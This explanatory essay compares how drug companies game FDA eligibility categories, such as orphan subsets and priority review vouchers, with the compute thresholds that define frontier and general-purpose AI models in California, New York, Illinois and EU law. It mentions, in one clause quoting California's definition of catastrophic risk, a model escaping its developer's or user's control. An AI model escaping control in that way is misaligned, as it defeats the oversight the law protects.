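# How Firms Game Fast-Track Drug Categories, and What It Means for Defining Frontier and General-Purpose AI in Law

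## Drug designations and AI categories: the background

Many laws define a class of products and attach a benefit or a duty to membership. Such a class is an eligibility category. In the United States, a drug that counts as a treatment for a rare disease earns its maker a tax credit. In California, the developer of an AI model that counts as a "frontier model" must meet reporting duties.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a medicine may go on sale, has administered such categories since 1983, so drug companies have had four decades to learn where the limits are. The categories for AI models are much newer. The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024, California adopted a frontier-model law in September 2025, and New York and Illinois followed. Because there is not yet a long record of how firms respond to the AI definitions, the drug record is a reasonable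 place to look for how well a legal definition works once companies with money at stake study it closely.

### How a drug gets special status

A company developing a drug (its "sponsor") first tests it in the laboratory and in animals, then in people. Phase 1 trials check safety in a small group, phase 2 trials look for early signs that the drug works, and phase 3 trials test it in larger numbers. The sponsor then files an application, which the FDA normally aims to review in ten months. *Special FDA designations for drug development* (Michaeli, Michaeli and colleagues, 2023) describes five programmes that make this process easier for drugs for serious or rare diseases. The legal standard of safety and efficacy has stayed the same since 1962, but the programmes change the financial incentives, the attention a drug gets from officials, the speed of the process or the kind of evidence the FDA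 will accept. A sixth benefit, the priority review voucher, works as a prize.

| Status, and year it began | Test and evidence | Who asks, and when | What the sponsor gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orphan designation (1983) | The disease affects fewer than 200,000 people in the US, or sales could not be expected to recover the drug's costs. The sponsor submits population figures and a scientific reason to expect an effect. | The sponsor, at any time before the marketing application | A 25% tax credit on clinical research costs, grants, no application fee, and seven years of market exclusivity after approval |
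| Fast track (1997) | A serious condition, and data showing potential to meet an unmet medical need. Early on, laboratory or animal data can be enough. | The sponsor, from the start of human trials | More meetings with the FDA, and review of the application in instalments |
| Breakthrough therapy (2012) | A serious condition, and preliminary evidence from patients of a substantial improvement over existing treatments | The sponsor, ideally before phase 2 ends | Everything fast track gives, plus intensive guidance involving senior FDA staff |
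| Accelerated approval (1992) | A serious condition, an advantage over existing treatments, and trial results on a stand-in measure reasonably likely to predict real benefit | The sponsor, usually after discussion with the FDA during development | Earlier approval, normally with a duty to confirm the benefit in a further trial |
| Priority review (1992) | A serious condition, and a significant improvement in safety or effectiveness, judged on the full application | The FDA decides for each application at filing; the sponsor may ask | A review goal of six months instead of ten |
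| Priority review voucher (2007) | Approval of a qualifying drug for a neglected tropical disease; Congress later added rare childhood diseases and defences against public-health threats, with expiry dates | The sponsor, in its application; the FDA awards the voucher on approval | A faster review for some other drug, which the holder can use or sell |

Orphan, fast track and breakthrough status are designations, formal decisions the FDA makes at the sponsor's request, usually well before approval. Accelerated approval is a route to approval based on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as tumour shrinkage that stands in for what patients care about, such as living longer. Priority review only shortens the FDA's review of an application after it is submitted. One drug can hold several of these statuses at once.

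The tests also differ in how much judgment they require. A drug usually qualifies for orphan status through a bright-line test, in which an official compares one number with a fixed threshold. A disease counts as rare if it has fewer than 200,000 US patients. (The alternative route, through unrecoverable costs, requires an estimate of future sales.) Breakthrough status depends on a judged test, in which officials weigh evidence and decide whether an improvement is "substantial". Reasonable officials can disagree about that decision. With the bright-line test, they can disagree about which patients to count, but not about whether the total is below the threshold.

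Congress created the orphan programme because few companies would pay to develop a drug that only a small number of patients could buy. Michaeli and colleagues report that by the 1980s, 20 to 25 million Americans had one of about 5,000 rare diseases, and most had no treatment. The application fee waiver alone can save a company more than $3 million, and one study in their review found that a company's share price rose by 3.36% after it announced an orphan designation. Congress halved the tax credit from 50% to 25% in 2017 but kept the exclusivity period. Between 1983 and the end of 2021, the FDA granted 6,143 orphan designations and approved 1,033 of the designated drugs, so most designations had not led to a product on the market.

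Of the 666 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2003 to 2022, two-thirds had at least one of the five special statuses. Priority review was the most common, at 55%, followed by orphan designation at 42%, fast track at 32% and accelerated approval at 15%. Of the drugs approved after Congress created breakthrough designation, 29% received it. The orphan share rose from 20% of approvals in 2003 to 54% in 2022. This growth could mean that the incentive worked, that firms learned to fit the definition, or both, and it is impossible to tell which from the totals alone.

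### Training compute

Most AI categories use a different sort of number, training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A modern AI model is a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable values, called parameters or "weights". Training means repeatedly showing the model data and adjusting the parameters so that its outputs improve. Training compute is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOPs. Floating-point numbers are the format in which computers usually store values with a fractional part. The EU definition of a floating-point operation, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, covers any mathematical operation or assignment involving such numbers. The American state laws also count operations on integers.

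In these laws, FLOP means a total number of floating-point operations. It is easily confused with FLOPS, which usually means floating-point operations per second, a measure of a chip's speed.

For a standard language model, a rule of thumb gives a fair estimate of the main training run:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

A token is a word or piece of a word in the training text. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to produce the model's prediction, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more per parameter. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) operations, or 2.4 × 10^25. Developers then usually refine the model by fine-tuning it on selected examples, or by reinforcement learning, which rewards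 the model for succeeding at tasks. The formula leaves out the operations these stages add.

Three thresholds recur in the AI laws and their guidance: 10^23, 10^25 and 10^26 operations. A data centre with 10,000 chips, each performing 10^15 useful operations per second, would reach 10^23 in less than three hours, 10^25 in about twelve days and 10^26 in just under four months.

### The frontier model in three American states

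California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, defines a "foundation model" as one that is trained on a broad data set, designed for "generality of output", and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA's archive of AI laws). A "frontier model" is a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. This total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" the developer makes to an existing foundation model.

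A "frontier developer" is a person who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. Compute the person intends to use counts along with compute already used, so a firm can enter the category on the first day of a training run. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

In its findings, the California legislature also said it aimed to address serious risks from the "very most advanced" systems while sparing smaller companies behind the frontier. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological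 or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight; or a model's escape from its developer's or user's control. The test for a frontier model is based on generality and compute and includes none of these criteria. It uses compute as a proxy for danger, whether or not it is a good one.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model, covering matters such as intended uses and restrictions on use. It must report critical safety incidents, may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and may not silence or punish employees in safety roles who raise concerns. Only large frontier developers must also write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. They must include summaries of their risk assessments in the transparency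 report and regularly send the state summaries of any assessment of risks from using their models internally. The act's civil penalty, up to $1 million per violation, applies only to large frontier developers. A start-up with $50 million in revenue that trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations therefore has duties under the act but does not face this penalty.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally differed more from California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, then signed an amended version on 27 March 2026 that substantially overhauled the original, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The original included a floor of $100 million in compute cost and covered distilled models, which are smaller models that learn from the outputs of a larger one. The amendments removed both provisions, according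 to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. The definitions of foundation model, frontier model and large frontier developer in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now match California's. The act applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, and it exempts accredited universities in the state when they conduct academic research.

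Illinois SB 315 became law on 6 July 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It uses the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* goes beyond the other two laws by requiring large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year to examine their compliance with the framework and transparency rules. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier AI rules, California's legislature had added a third-party audit requirement to its own bill and then removed it.

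| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with framework and audit duties from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Disclosure statement that large frontier developers file with the state | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | Yes, yearly |

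All three laws shorten the deadline for reporting an incident to 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations by large frontier developers, and a firm that fails to file its disclosure statement can owe $1,000 a day.

The 10^26 threshold comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The Center for Data Innovation says that no model on the market had reached it then, and sees no strong technical basis for it. Whether the threshold still identifies the right models is disputed.

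### The European categories

The EU's AI Act has a wide category with a narrower one inside it. A "general-purpose AI model" is one that displays "significant generality", is "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be built into many other systems or applications. The definition excludes models in research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. It sets no numerical threshold, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, supplied one in guidance in July 2025. SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* (2025) reports that the category includes models trained with more than 10^23 operations that can generate language, or images or video from text.

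Providers of all general-purpose models must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Exemptions apply to some models under free and open-source licences.

The narrower category is the general-purpose model "with systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model qualifies if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. This standard therefore changes as the best models improve. A model also qualifies if the Commission decides, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

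The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. A provider whose model meets the condition must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting it, or of learning that it will. With that notice, the provider may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The classification is therefore a rebuttable presumption, which stands unless the provider proves it wrong. The Commission may also designate an unreported model. It must amend the thresholds when technical progress makes that necessary, whereas California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature.

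Providers of systemic-risk models have additional duties under *Article 55* of the Act. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents.

The EU threshold is 10^25 operations, while the threshold in California, New York and Illinois is 10^26. The model in the worked example above, at 2.4 × 10^25 operations, would therefore fall under the EU presumption but would not be a frontier model in any of the three states. Its developer could have to notify the Commission and evaluate the model while having no obligations under the state acts, whatever its revenue, provided it had no other model above 10^26.

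### Who can tell whether a model is in or out

A category works only if someone can check a claim to be inside or outside it. Drug firms usually want to qualify for their categories, while AI developers usually want to stay out of theirs. For drugs, the check is an established part of the procedure. A sponsor that wants orphan status must apply and submit its evidence, and an FDA official can compare its patient count with published studies of the disease. The official may be wrong, or the sponsor may have described the disease cleverly, but someone outside the company makes a decision before the sponsor gets the benefit.

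The American AI laws depend on self-classification, meaning that the regulated firm decides whether the category applies to it. The developer counts its computing operations from its own records and acts on the result, and no state official designates a frontier model. New York will publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed disclosure statements, but a firm missing from the list may be below the threshold or may have miscounted. In Illinois, an auditor becomes involved only after a company has accepted that it is a large frontier developer. In Europe, the Commission can apply the category to a model that its provider has not reported, but it must first learn enough about the model to suspect that it should have been reported.

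California's SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to review the law's definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer every year, with the first assessment due by 1 January 2027. The department must consider how complex it is to determine whether the law covers a firm, and whether the firm can know this before training or deployment. It must also consider "external verifiability", aiming for definitions that parties other than the developer can verify.

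## What counts as gaming a category

A firm games a category when it meets or escapes the wording of the definition through a change that doesn't affect what the legislature wanted the category to pick out. The firm may change the product, its description, the date of the claim or the way it counts. A developer that removes a dangerous ability from its model to escape a safety law is not gaming the category, because the law was meant to address that danger. A product can also end up in the wrong category because the definition is out of date or was badly written. Each of these problems has a different remedy, so "gaming" should be defined narrowly.

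### Honest fit, drift and bad drafting

A product is an honest fit when it belongs in the category. This is true even if the company chose to work on a rare disease because of the tax credit, since Congress created the credit to attract that investment. Mike Lanthier, an FDA analyst, argued in 2017 that most orphan drugs are honest fits. According to his figures, reported in *FDA Analyst Counters Critiques of Orphan Drug Act* (Mezher 2017), the FDA approved 451 orphan drugs between 1983 and 2016, and for 374 of them (83%) the first approved use was a rare disease. Three-quarters of those 374 never gained another use, and only 7% later gained one in a common disease. This weakens the charge that firms use orphan status as a first step toward selling drugs for common diseases. The figures offer little evidence of how many firms qualified by dividing a common disease into rare subtypes, because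 the analysis accepts the FDA's classification of each use.

A definition drifts when changes in the world make it miss its target, even though nobody has tried to get around it. If better training methods let developers build highly capable models with fewer than 10^26 operations, the American state laws will miss those models through drift. A developer that stops a training run at 9.9 × 10^25 operations solely to stay outside the law is gaming it. The two models could be identical, so telling gaming from drift depends on why the developer used that many operations, which the developer knows and an outsider usually does not.

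When a category is badly drafted, its wording is wrong from the start, and a product qualifies on a plain reading without any manoeuvre. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) describes a dispute involving two seizure drugs, Valtoco and Libervant, over whether an orphan drug's seven years of exclusivity cover only its approved use or the whole disease. The FDA warned that the broader reading would encourage companies to win approval for a narrow use and then block competitors from the rest of the disease. The court adopted the broader reading because it held that the plain text was decisive. A company that follows this strategy now is relying on a right that the court found in the statute.

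In a doubtful case, the first question is whether the product's status matches the category's purpose. If it does, the case is honest fit. If it does not, the next question is whether the product would have had the same status without the firm's change. A status that depends on the change points to gaming. Otherwise, the definition is at fault. Either it once picked out the right products and has since drifted, or it was badly drafted from the start.

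### Five kinds of gaming

Each kind has a test, which compares the firm's real claim with an imagined one.

| Kind | What the firm changes | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redescribing the product | Only the description | Remove the label and compare the product before and after. It is the same. | A developer markets a general AI model as a coding tool without altering its abilities (invented) |
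| Redesigning it to land just past a line | The product, by little more than the threshold requires | Imagine a slightly different threshold. The design would move with it. | Nvidia built chips just under American export limits |
| Splitting it | The number of claims or units | Add the parts back together. The whole falls on the other side of the line. | A company claims one small group of a common disease's patients after another |
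| Timing the claim | The date | Imagine the same claim some months earlier or later. The result differs. | Gilead claimed orphan status for its Covid-19 drug remdesivir while US cases were below 200,000 |
| Exploiting a vague word | The meaning it gives the word | Write out each plausible meaning. The product qualifies under one and fails under another. | A company argues over what "previously approved" means |

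These tests identify a method but do not prove gaming, since an honest firm may also file early or land just under a threshold by chance. One scheme can combine several methods. For example, companies that split cancers into subtypes to collect orphan approvals also redescribe the disease. The Incidental Economist's *Thinking straight about orphan drugs, Part 5* calls this splitting "salami slicing."

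It is hard to prove that a company timed an application to avoid a new rule, even when the dates look suspicious. Companies that develop tropical disease drugs can earn a priority review voucher, a saleable right to a faster FDA review. In 2017 Congress tightened the conditions for applications submitted after 30 September. Novartis later won a voucher under the old conditions for triclabendazole, a treatment for liver fluke. Brennan (2019), in *Tropical Disease PRV Fix Didn't Stop Novartis From Winning Another*, found that the FDA's approval letter dated the "first portion" of the application to 21 September 2017, nine days before the deadline, and the application itself to June 2018. Novartis had also run several clinical investigations of its own, and it is unclear from the dates alone whether it hurried to avoid the new rule.

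The phrase "previously approved" decided a dispute over Sezaby, an injectable form of the old sedative phenobarbital that treats seizures in newborn babies. A drug cannot earn a voucher for rare childhood diseases if the FDA has previously approved its active ingredient in another application. The FDA approved Sezaby in November 2022 but refused the voucher, according to FDA Law Blog's *When Is an Approval Not an Approval Before 1962* (2025). Lachman Consultants' *Court Rules FDA Erred in Not Granting Pediatric Rare Disease Voucher* (2025) explains that the FDA refused because a 1962 law had "deemed approved" a 1939 application for a tablet containing phenobarbital. A federal court held that no product containing phenobarbital sodium had been "previously approved" in the statute's sense, and the company received its voucher, according to Sharma's *US District Court grants summary judgement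 in favour of SPARC* (2025). Sezaby meets the test of a status that depends on a vague word, but calling it gaming would be harsh, because the company had made a new formulation without benzyl alcohol or propylene glycol and a judge agreed with its reading.

### When gaming pays

A firm that cares only about money will game a category when

q·V > c + p·F

V is the value of the status, and q is the chance of getting it. The cost of the change is c, the chance that someone detects the manoeuvre is p, and the penalty if they do is F, which includes any fine, lost benefit or damage to sales. For a firm that wants to stay out of a category, V is the cost of the duties it avoids.

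Suppose, with invented numbers, that a status is worth $100 million to a firm, which has a 60% chance of getting it by making a change that costs $20 million. The firm also has a 30% chance of being caught, which would cost it $50 million. The expected gain is 0.6 × $100 million = $60 million, and the expected cost is $20 million + 0.3 × $50 million = $35 million, so the firm can expect to come out $25 million ahead by gaming the category. The table shows how a legislature could reverse this result by changing one term at a time.

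| Term | Legal design | Invented change | Gain against cost ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| V | Forbid the holder to sell the benefit | V falls from 100 to 50 | 30 against 35 |
| q | Let officials refuse claims that defeat the category's purpose | q falls from 0.6 to 0.3 | 30 against 35 |
| c | Require a new clinical trial | c rises from 20 to 50 | 60 against 65 |
| p | Require an outside audit | p rises from 0.3 to 0.9 | 60 against 65 |
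| F | Add fines and cancel the status | F rises from 50 to 150 | 60 against 65 |

The designs affect honest firms differently. Halving V halves the reward for everyone, including the companies the legislature hoped to attract. Giving officials more discretion lowers q for gamers but also leaves honest applicants less certain. A trial requirement burdens honest firms less, because a company developing a new drug has to run trials anyway, so the extra cost falls mainly on companies that would otherwise have filed old data.

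Gaming stays within the law's wording, so there is often no offence to penalise, and F is zero unless the legislature forbids the manoeuvre itself or lets officials take the benefit back. The law on vouchers for childhood diseases offers one small example of taking the benefit back. The FDA may revoke the voucher if the company does not market the drug in the US within a year of approval, according to *FDA's Priority Review Voucher Programs* (2020), a study by GAO, Congress's audit office.

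The FDA has also tried a voucher with a lower V, the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher, which applied to one specific product and which companies could not transfer. *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026) said in November that the agency had awarded none of these vouchers since its commissioner left in May, although the health department said the pilot was continuing.

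### Vouchers for drugs long sold abroad

The economists David Ridley, Henry Grabowski and Jeff Moe proposed the original voucher in 2006 to encourage treatments for diseases of the poor. Congress adopted the idea the next year, as FDA Law Blog's *Can the Tropical PRV Have Its Moment (Again?)* (2025) recounts. To qualify, a drug had to treat a listed tropical disease, merit priority review itself and contain no active ingredient that the FDA had approved in another application. An ingredient could therefore count as new even if it was already used abroad, and according to GAO, the FDA does not check for foreign use.

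The same rule excluded some useful work. *The Tropical Disease Priority Review Voucher* (Berman and Radhakrishna, 2017) gives the example of paromomycin, which the FDA had approved as an oral treatment for amoebic infection. A company could not earn a voucher by developing an injected or topical form for leishmaniasis, a different parasitic disease, but it could earn one by bringing in miltefosine, which other countries already used for leishmaniasis.

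India approved miltefosine, a former cancer drug, for leishmaniasis in 2002, according to Goh, Outterson and Kesselheim (2026), in *Priority without progress*. Public bodies, including the World Health Organization, had helped develop it. The Canadian company Paladin bought the drug in 2008 for $8.5 million and spent about $10 million more on US approval, according to Doshi (2014), in *US incentive scheme for neglected diseases*. The FDA approved it in March 2014 on an application that drew on existing studies. Knight Therapeutics, a spin-off with two employees, received the voucher and sold it to Gilead that November for $125 million. Under the decision rule, with that sale price, costs of $18.5 million and no penalty, filing is worthwhile whenever the chance of success is above about 15%. The drug went on sale in the US only in April 2016, at roughly $57,600 a course, according to Shahriar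 and Alpern (2020), in *Antiparasitic Drugs in the United States*.

**Benznidazole.** Roche launched this treatment for Chagas disease, another parasitic infection, in 1971. The FDA made Chagas an eligible disease in 2015 and approved the drug for children in August 2017, making it the first Chagas treatment approved in the US. Novo Nordisk bought the voucher for an undisclosed price and used it for a diabetes pill. The development partners had agreed on the sale in advance and expected the proceeds to help keep the drug affordable, according to Pink Sheet's *Proceeds From Chagas Treatment Priority Review Voucher Will Help Ensure Access*. One partner, the non-profit drug developer DNDi, had criticised the miltefosine voucher because patients still had no assured access to that drug. Access to benznidazole improved only slightly after approval. Goh and colleagues cite a study in which the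 number of US patients obtaining it rose from under five a month to 13.

American families were already importing deflazacort, a steroid for the fatal muscle disease Duchenne muscular dystrophy, for about $1,200 a year when Marathon Pharmaceuticals won approval for it in February 2017. Marathon set a list price of $89,000. It said it had conducted 17 laboratory and clinical studies, but the 196-person trial that supported approval had finished in 1995, according to the Daily Herald's *An old drug gets a new price, $89,000 per year*. After a public outcry, Marathon delayed the launch and sold the drug to PTC Therapeutics for $140 million plus royalties, the Associated Press (2017) reported. The sale did not include the voucher Marathon had received for the approval, which ViiV Healthcare bought for $130 million, so Marathon still benefited from that reward despite the outcry.

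The higher V is, the more a firm gains from exploiting a gap in the wording. Voucher prices have varied widely. GAO found that vouchers sold for as little as $67.5 million in 2014 and as much as $350 million in 2015, then for $80 million to $130 million between 2017 and 2019. Prices have since risen. In February 2026 the owners of a voucher for a Menkes disease drug agreed to sell it for $205 million, according to Salgaller (2026), in *CRADA Leads to Sale of Rare Pediatric Disease PRV*. The Sezaby voucher was to sell for $195 million, according to GeneOnline's *SPARC Sells Rare Pediatric Disease Priority Review Voucher for $195 Million* (2026), and Egetis Therapeutics agreed to sell one granted that September for $190 million.

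Whether the three older awards were abuse depends largely on what Congress wanted from the vouchers. If it wanted new treatments, the awards missed that aim because they went to old ones. Aaron Kesselheim, a Harvard professor of medicine, called the deflazacort award "gaming the system". Goh, Kesselheim and colleagues found that about half of the 14 drugs and vaccines that earned tropical vouchers had been in use in an affected country before US approval, and they recommend repeal. Evidence that the vouchers encourage new research is also thin. GAO found three studies of the programmes' effect on drug development, and only the one on childhood diseases detected an effect. In that study, eligible drugs were more likely to move from phase 1 to phase 2 trials, but the number of new drugs entering trials did not rise.

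If Congress wanted Americans to have approved treatments, the awards look much better. Approval usually brings insurance coverage, and Marathon estimated that only 7% to 9% of boys with Duchenne were getting deflazacort before it was approved. A doctor who treated many of them told the Daily Herald that some families could never have afforded even the imported version. Knight's chief executive said Paladin had spent "years and millions of dollars" improving the miltefosine application. All seven drug companies GAO consulted said vouchers had influenced their development decisions, although companies that benefit from a subsidy have reason to say so.

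The programmes' stated aim was to encourage drug development, which supports the critics' view of their purpose. Even so, miltefosine, benznidazole and deflazacort are better examples of bad drafting than of gaming. Their owners applied for approval, the act that earns a voucher, with drugs that already met the wording. They did not have to split a disease, stretch a word's meaning or rush a filing. The drugs' histories were public and the companies had broken no rule, so more inspections or larger fines would have made no difference, and Congress had to change the wording.

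Congress did so for tropical diseases in 2017. An application must now report at least one new clinical investigation that the company conducted or sponsored and that was essential to approval, according to FDA's *Tropical Disease Priority Review Voucher Program*. The company must also attest that nobody had submitted those reports for marketing approval in India, Brazil, Thailand or a group of other countries before 27 September 2007. These conditions raise c in the decision rule for any company hoping to file old data. Ridley's *Priorities for the Priority Review Voucher* (2017) had suggested a similar condition. Ridley had earlier told Doshi that he would go further and exclude drugs approved abroad several years before, which would have denied Knight its voucher. An old drug with a new trial can still qualify, as Doctors Without Borders points out in *Novartis Secures FDA Innovation Prize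 30 Year Old Drug* (2019).

Congress did not extend the condition to the childhood disease programme, which had rewarded deflazacort. That programme began to lapse in December 2024, and Congress restored it in February 2026. Morgan Lewis' *FDA Grants First Voucher Under Restored Pediatric Disease Program* (2026) lists criteria including clinical data from studies in children and an active ingredient new to the FDA, but none about earlier sales abroad. A company could still earn a voucher for a drug that, like deflazacort, was already sold abroad.

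## Splitting a common disease into rare ones

The owners of miltefosine and deflazacort earned their vouchers without any manoeuvring. A company that wants orphan status has more room to manoeuvre, because it chooses which disease to name in its request. If too many people have the disease for it to qualify, the company can name a subtype with fewer patients.

### The 200,000-patient line

The Orphan Drug Act of 1983 originally used a financial test, which was hard to assess and required companies to show the government their internal forecasts, according to the National Academies' *Rare Diseases and Orphan Products* (2010). Congress added the limit of 200,000 patients in 1984.

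A patient count is easier to check than a sales forecast, but someone first has to decide what counts as one disease. Suppose 1.5 million Americans have a disease, and a company divides them into eight groups of 187,500, each below the 200,000-patient limit. If the FDA accepted any grouping, a drug that works for all 1.5 million people could receive eight orphan designations, with a tax credit for the trials in each group and seven years of exclusivity for each approved use.

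Companies are accused of "salami slicing" when they split a common disease into rare ones to win orphan status. Herder (2017) writes in *What Is the Purpose of the Orphan Drug Act?* that commentators have long worried about this because of the market advantages of orphan status. These include smaller trials, faster reviews and little competition. The FDA also warned, in a rule in the Federal Register (2013), that companies could "game" approvals by seeking one narrow approval after another for a drug whose overall use is not rare. It expected that companies would then test drugs in the narrowest group they could find, even when other patients stood to benefit, and that money would move away from diseases that really are rare.

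### The orphan subset rule

Until 2013, FDA regulations let a company seek orphan status for a "medically plausible" subset of a common disease. Many companies took the phrase to mean any group of patients that doctors could tell apart from the rest. When the FDA proposed new wording in the Federal Register (2011), it said some companies had asked for a designation covering one stage or grade of a cancer, with no plausible argument that the drug would be unsafe for people at other stages. Others had defined the subset as the patients who met the entry criteria for their clinical trial.

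The FDA received 324 requests for orphan designation in 2010 and refused or suspended 124 of them. In 79 cases, almost a quarter of all requests, the company had not identified an acceptable subset.

The FDA blamed confusing language for the weak requests, but companies that understood the language may have applied anyway because applying cost so little. The agency estimated that preparing a request took 150 hours and cost about $6,900. Under the decision rule in the previous section, and with no penalty for a refusal, a company that valued the status at only $1 million would gain by applying whenever its chance of success was above 0.7%.

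The final rule took effect in August 2013. It replaced "medically plausible" with a definition of an orphan subset. Under that definition, the drug may suit patients in the subset, but its use in the remaining patients "would be inappropriate owing to some property(ies) of the drug". An official can apply the rule in four steps.

1. **Decide what the disease is.** Officials consider how the condition arises, its course, its prognosis and its resistance to treatment. The FDA treats pneumonia in people with cystic fibrosis as a different disease from pneumonia that people catch in the community. It treats stage 1 and stage 4 breast cancer as the same disease.
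2. **Count everyone who has it.** If the total is below 200,000, the company does not need a subset, even if the drug would also help people with other diseases. One drug can hold separate designations for ovarian cancer, multiple myeloma and Kaposi's sarcoma, although together these might affect more than 200,000 people.
3. **If the disease is common, look for a property of the drug that rules out the other patients.** The drug may be so toxic that only people who cannot use safer treatments should take it. It may act on a target that only some tumours have. Or earlier trials may have found no significant activity in the other patients.
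4. **Count the patients in the subset.** The total must be below 200,000.

The FDA also listed reasons that are not enough to define a subset. A company's plan to study or sell the drug for one group is not enough, and neither are the entry criteria of its trial. A disease stage does not qualify unless something about the drug makes the drug unsuitable at other stages. A high price does not qualify either, even if it means few people will take the drug.

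The 200,000-patient threshold is a bright-line test, but its result depends on two judgments that officials have to make first: what counts as one disease, and whether the drug suits patients outside the group.

BIO (2012), a trade group for biotechnology companies, objected that the new wording seemed to create a different standard, which might conflict with the purposes of the act. The FDA answered that it had always applied the rule this way. The 79 deficient requests from 2010 support that answer, because the FDA had stopped them under the old wording.

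Many commenters also complained that they would have to prove a negative, that a drug would not help anyone outside the subset. The FDA replied that the evidence need not amount to scientific proof, but it rejected the suggestion that a good reason to treat the subset should be enough. It was right to reject this. If a drug works for everyone with a disease, there is a good reason to treat each eighth of them, so a firm could again split the disease into eight subsets.

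The complaint does point to a weakness, though. A company can request a designation before it starts developing a drug, when nobody knows much about how the drug affects other patients. The same company would usually run any tests in those patients, and it could lose its orphan status by finding that the drug works for them too.

### A worked example

If 12% of the 1.5 million patients in the earlier example carry a particular mutation, that group has 180,000 people, which is below the orphan-disease threshold. Whether they form an orphan subset depends on the drug.

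| The drug | Do the 180,000 qualify? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| It blocks a faulty protein that only the mutation produces, and does nothing else | Yes | Its mechanism rules out everyone else |
| It reduces inflammation in all patients, but the company tests it only in people with the mutation | No | The restriction comes from the trial plan |
| Nobody is sure how it works, but completed trials found no significant activity in people without the mutation | Yes | Clinical experience rules out everyone else |
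| It works in all patients, but is highly toxic, and only people with the mutation fail to respond to a safer drug | Yes | Its toxicity makes it unsuitable for people who can take the safer drug |
| It works in all patients, but insurers will pay for it only in people with the mutation | No | The restriction comes from the price |
| It blocks the faulty protein and also a second protein that drives the disease in many other patients | Probably not | It may help those patients too |

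The patients, the mutation and the count are the same in every row. The rule is therefore hard to satisfy just by redescribing the group, because a new medical name does not change the answer. A company needs a drug that behaves differently, or evidence that its drug does.

With 1.5 million patients, a subset must still include less than 13.3% of them to fall below the 200,000-patient limit. If a more sensitive test found the mutation in 14% of patients, the subset would have 210,000 people and the drug would no longer qualify. Some biological markers also vary by degree. If every patient has some amount of a protein, a company can define "high" so that just under 200,000 people have a high level.

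### The European rule

In the European Union, a disease is rare if it affects no more than 5 in 10,000 people. The American limit works out to about 6 in 10,000. The rules on subsets differ more than these limits do.

A committee of the European Medicines Agency, the EU's drug regulator, assesses requests for orphan status. Committee members and agency staff described its approach to biological markers in a paper by Tsigkos, Llinares and colleagues (2014), in *Use of biomarkers in the context of orphan medicines designation*. The committee normally accepts only recognised diseases and makes exceptions for subsets rarely. A company that wants an exception has to meet two demands:

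- **A plausible link to the condition.** The marker that defines the subset must be a feature of the disease, and not merely of the patients who have it.
- **No effect outside the subset.** The drug must depend on the marker so closely that it would not work in the other patients.

The American rule has a close counterpart to the requirement that the drug not work outside the subset, but it does not require the subset's defining trait to be linked to the disease. The committee applied the link requirement in 2013, when a company sought orphan status for a lung cancer treatment for patients with HLA-A2, an immune marker. The committee was willing to accept that the treatment would not work in other patients, but it refused the subset because HLA-A2 describes a person's immune system rather than a distinct form of lung cancer. The company would have had a better argument under the American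 definition, since a property of the drug made it unsuitable for everyone else.

Tsigkos and colleagues explain that the link requirement prevents "never-ending" division of diseases by the genetic or immune features of individual patients. Every common disease affects people with many different immune types. Without the requirement, a company that developed a treatment for each type could turn one common disease into a long list of rare ones.

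In 2012 a company proposed a subset of breast cancers with high levels of P-gp, a protein that can make tumours resistant to drugs. It said its target population was the 25% of P-gp-positive cancers it expected to resist several drugs. The committee noted that P-gp may be present in close to 100% of breast cancer patients. It found no clinical evidence for a 25% cut-off and called the figure arbitrary.

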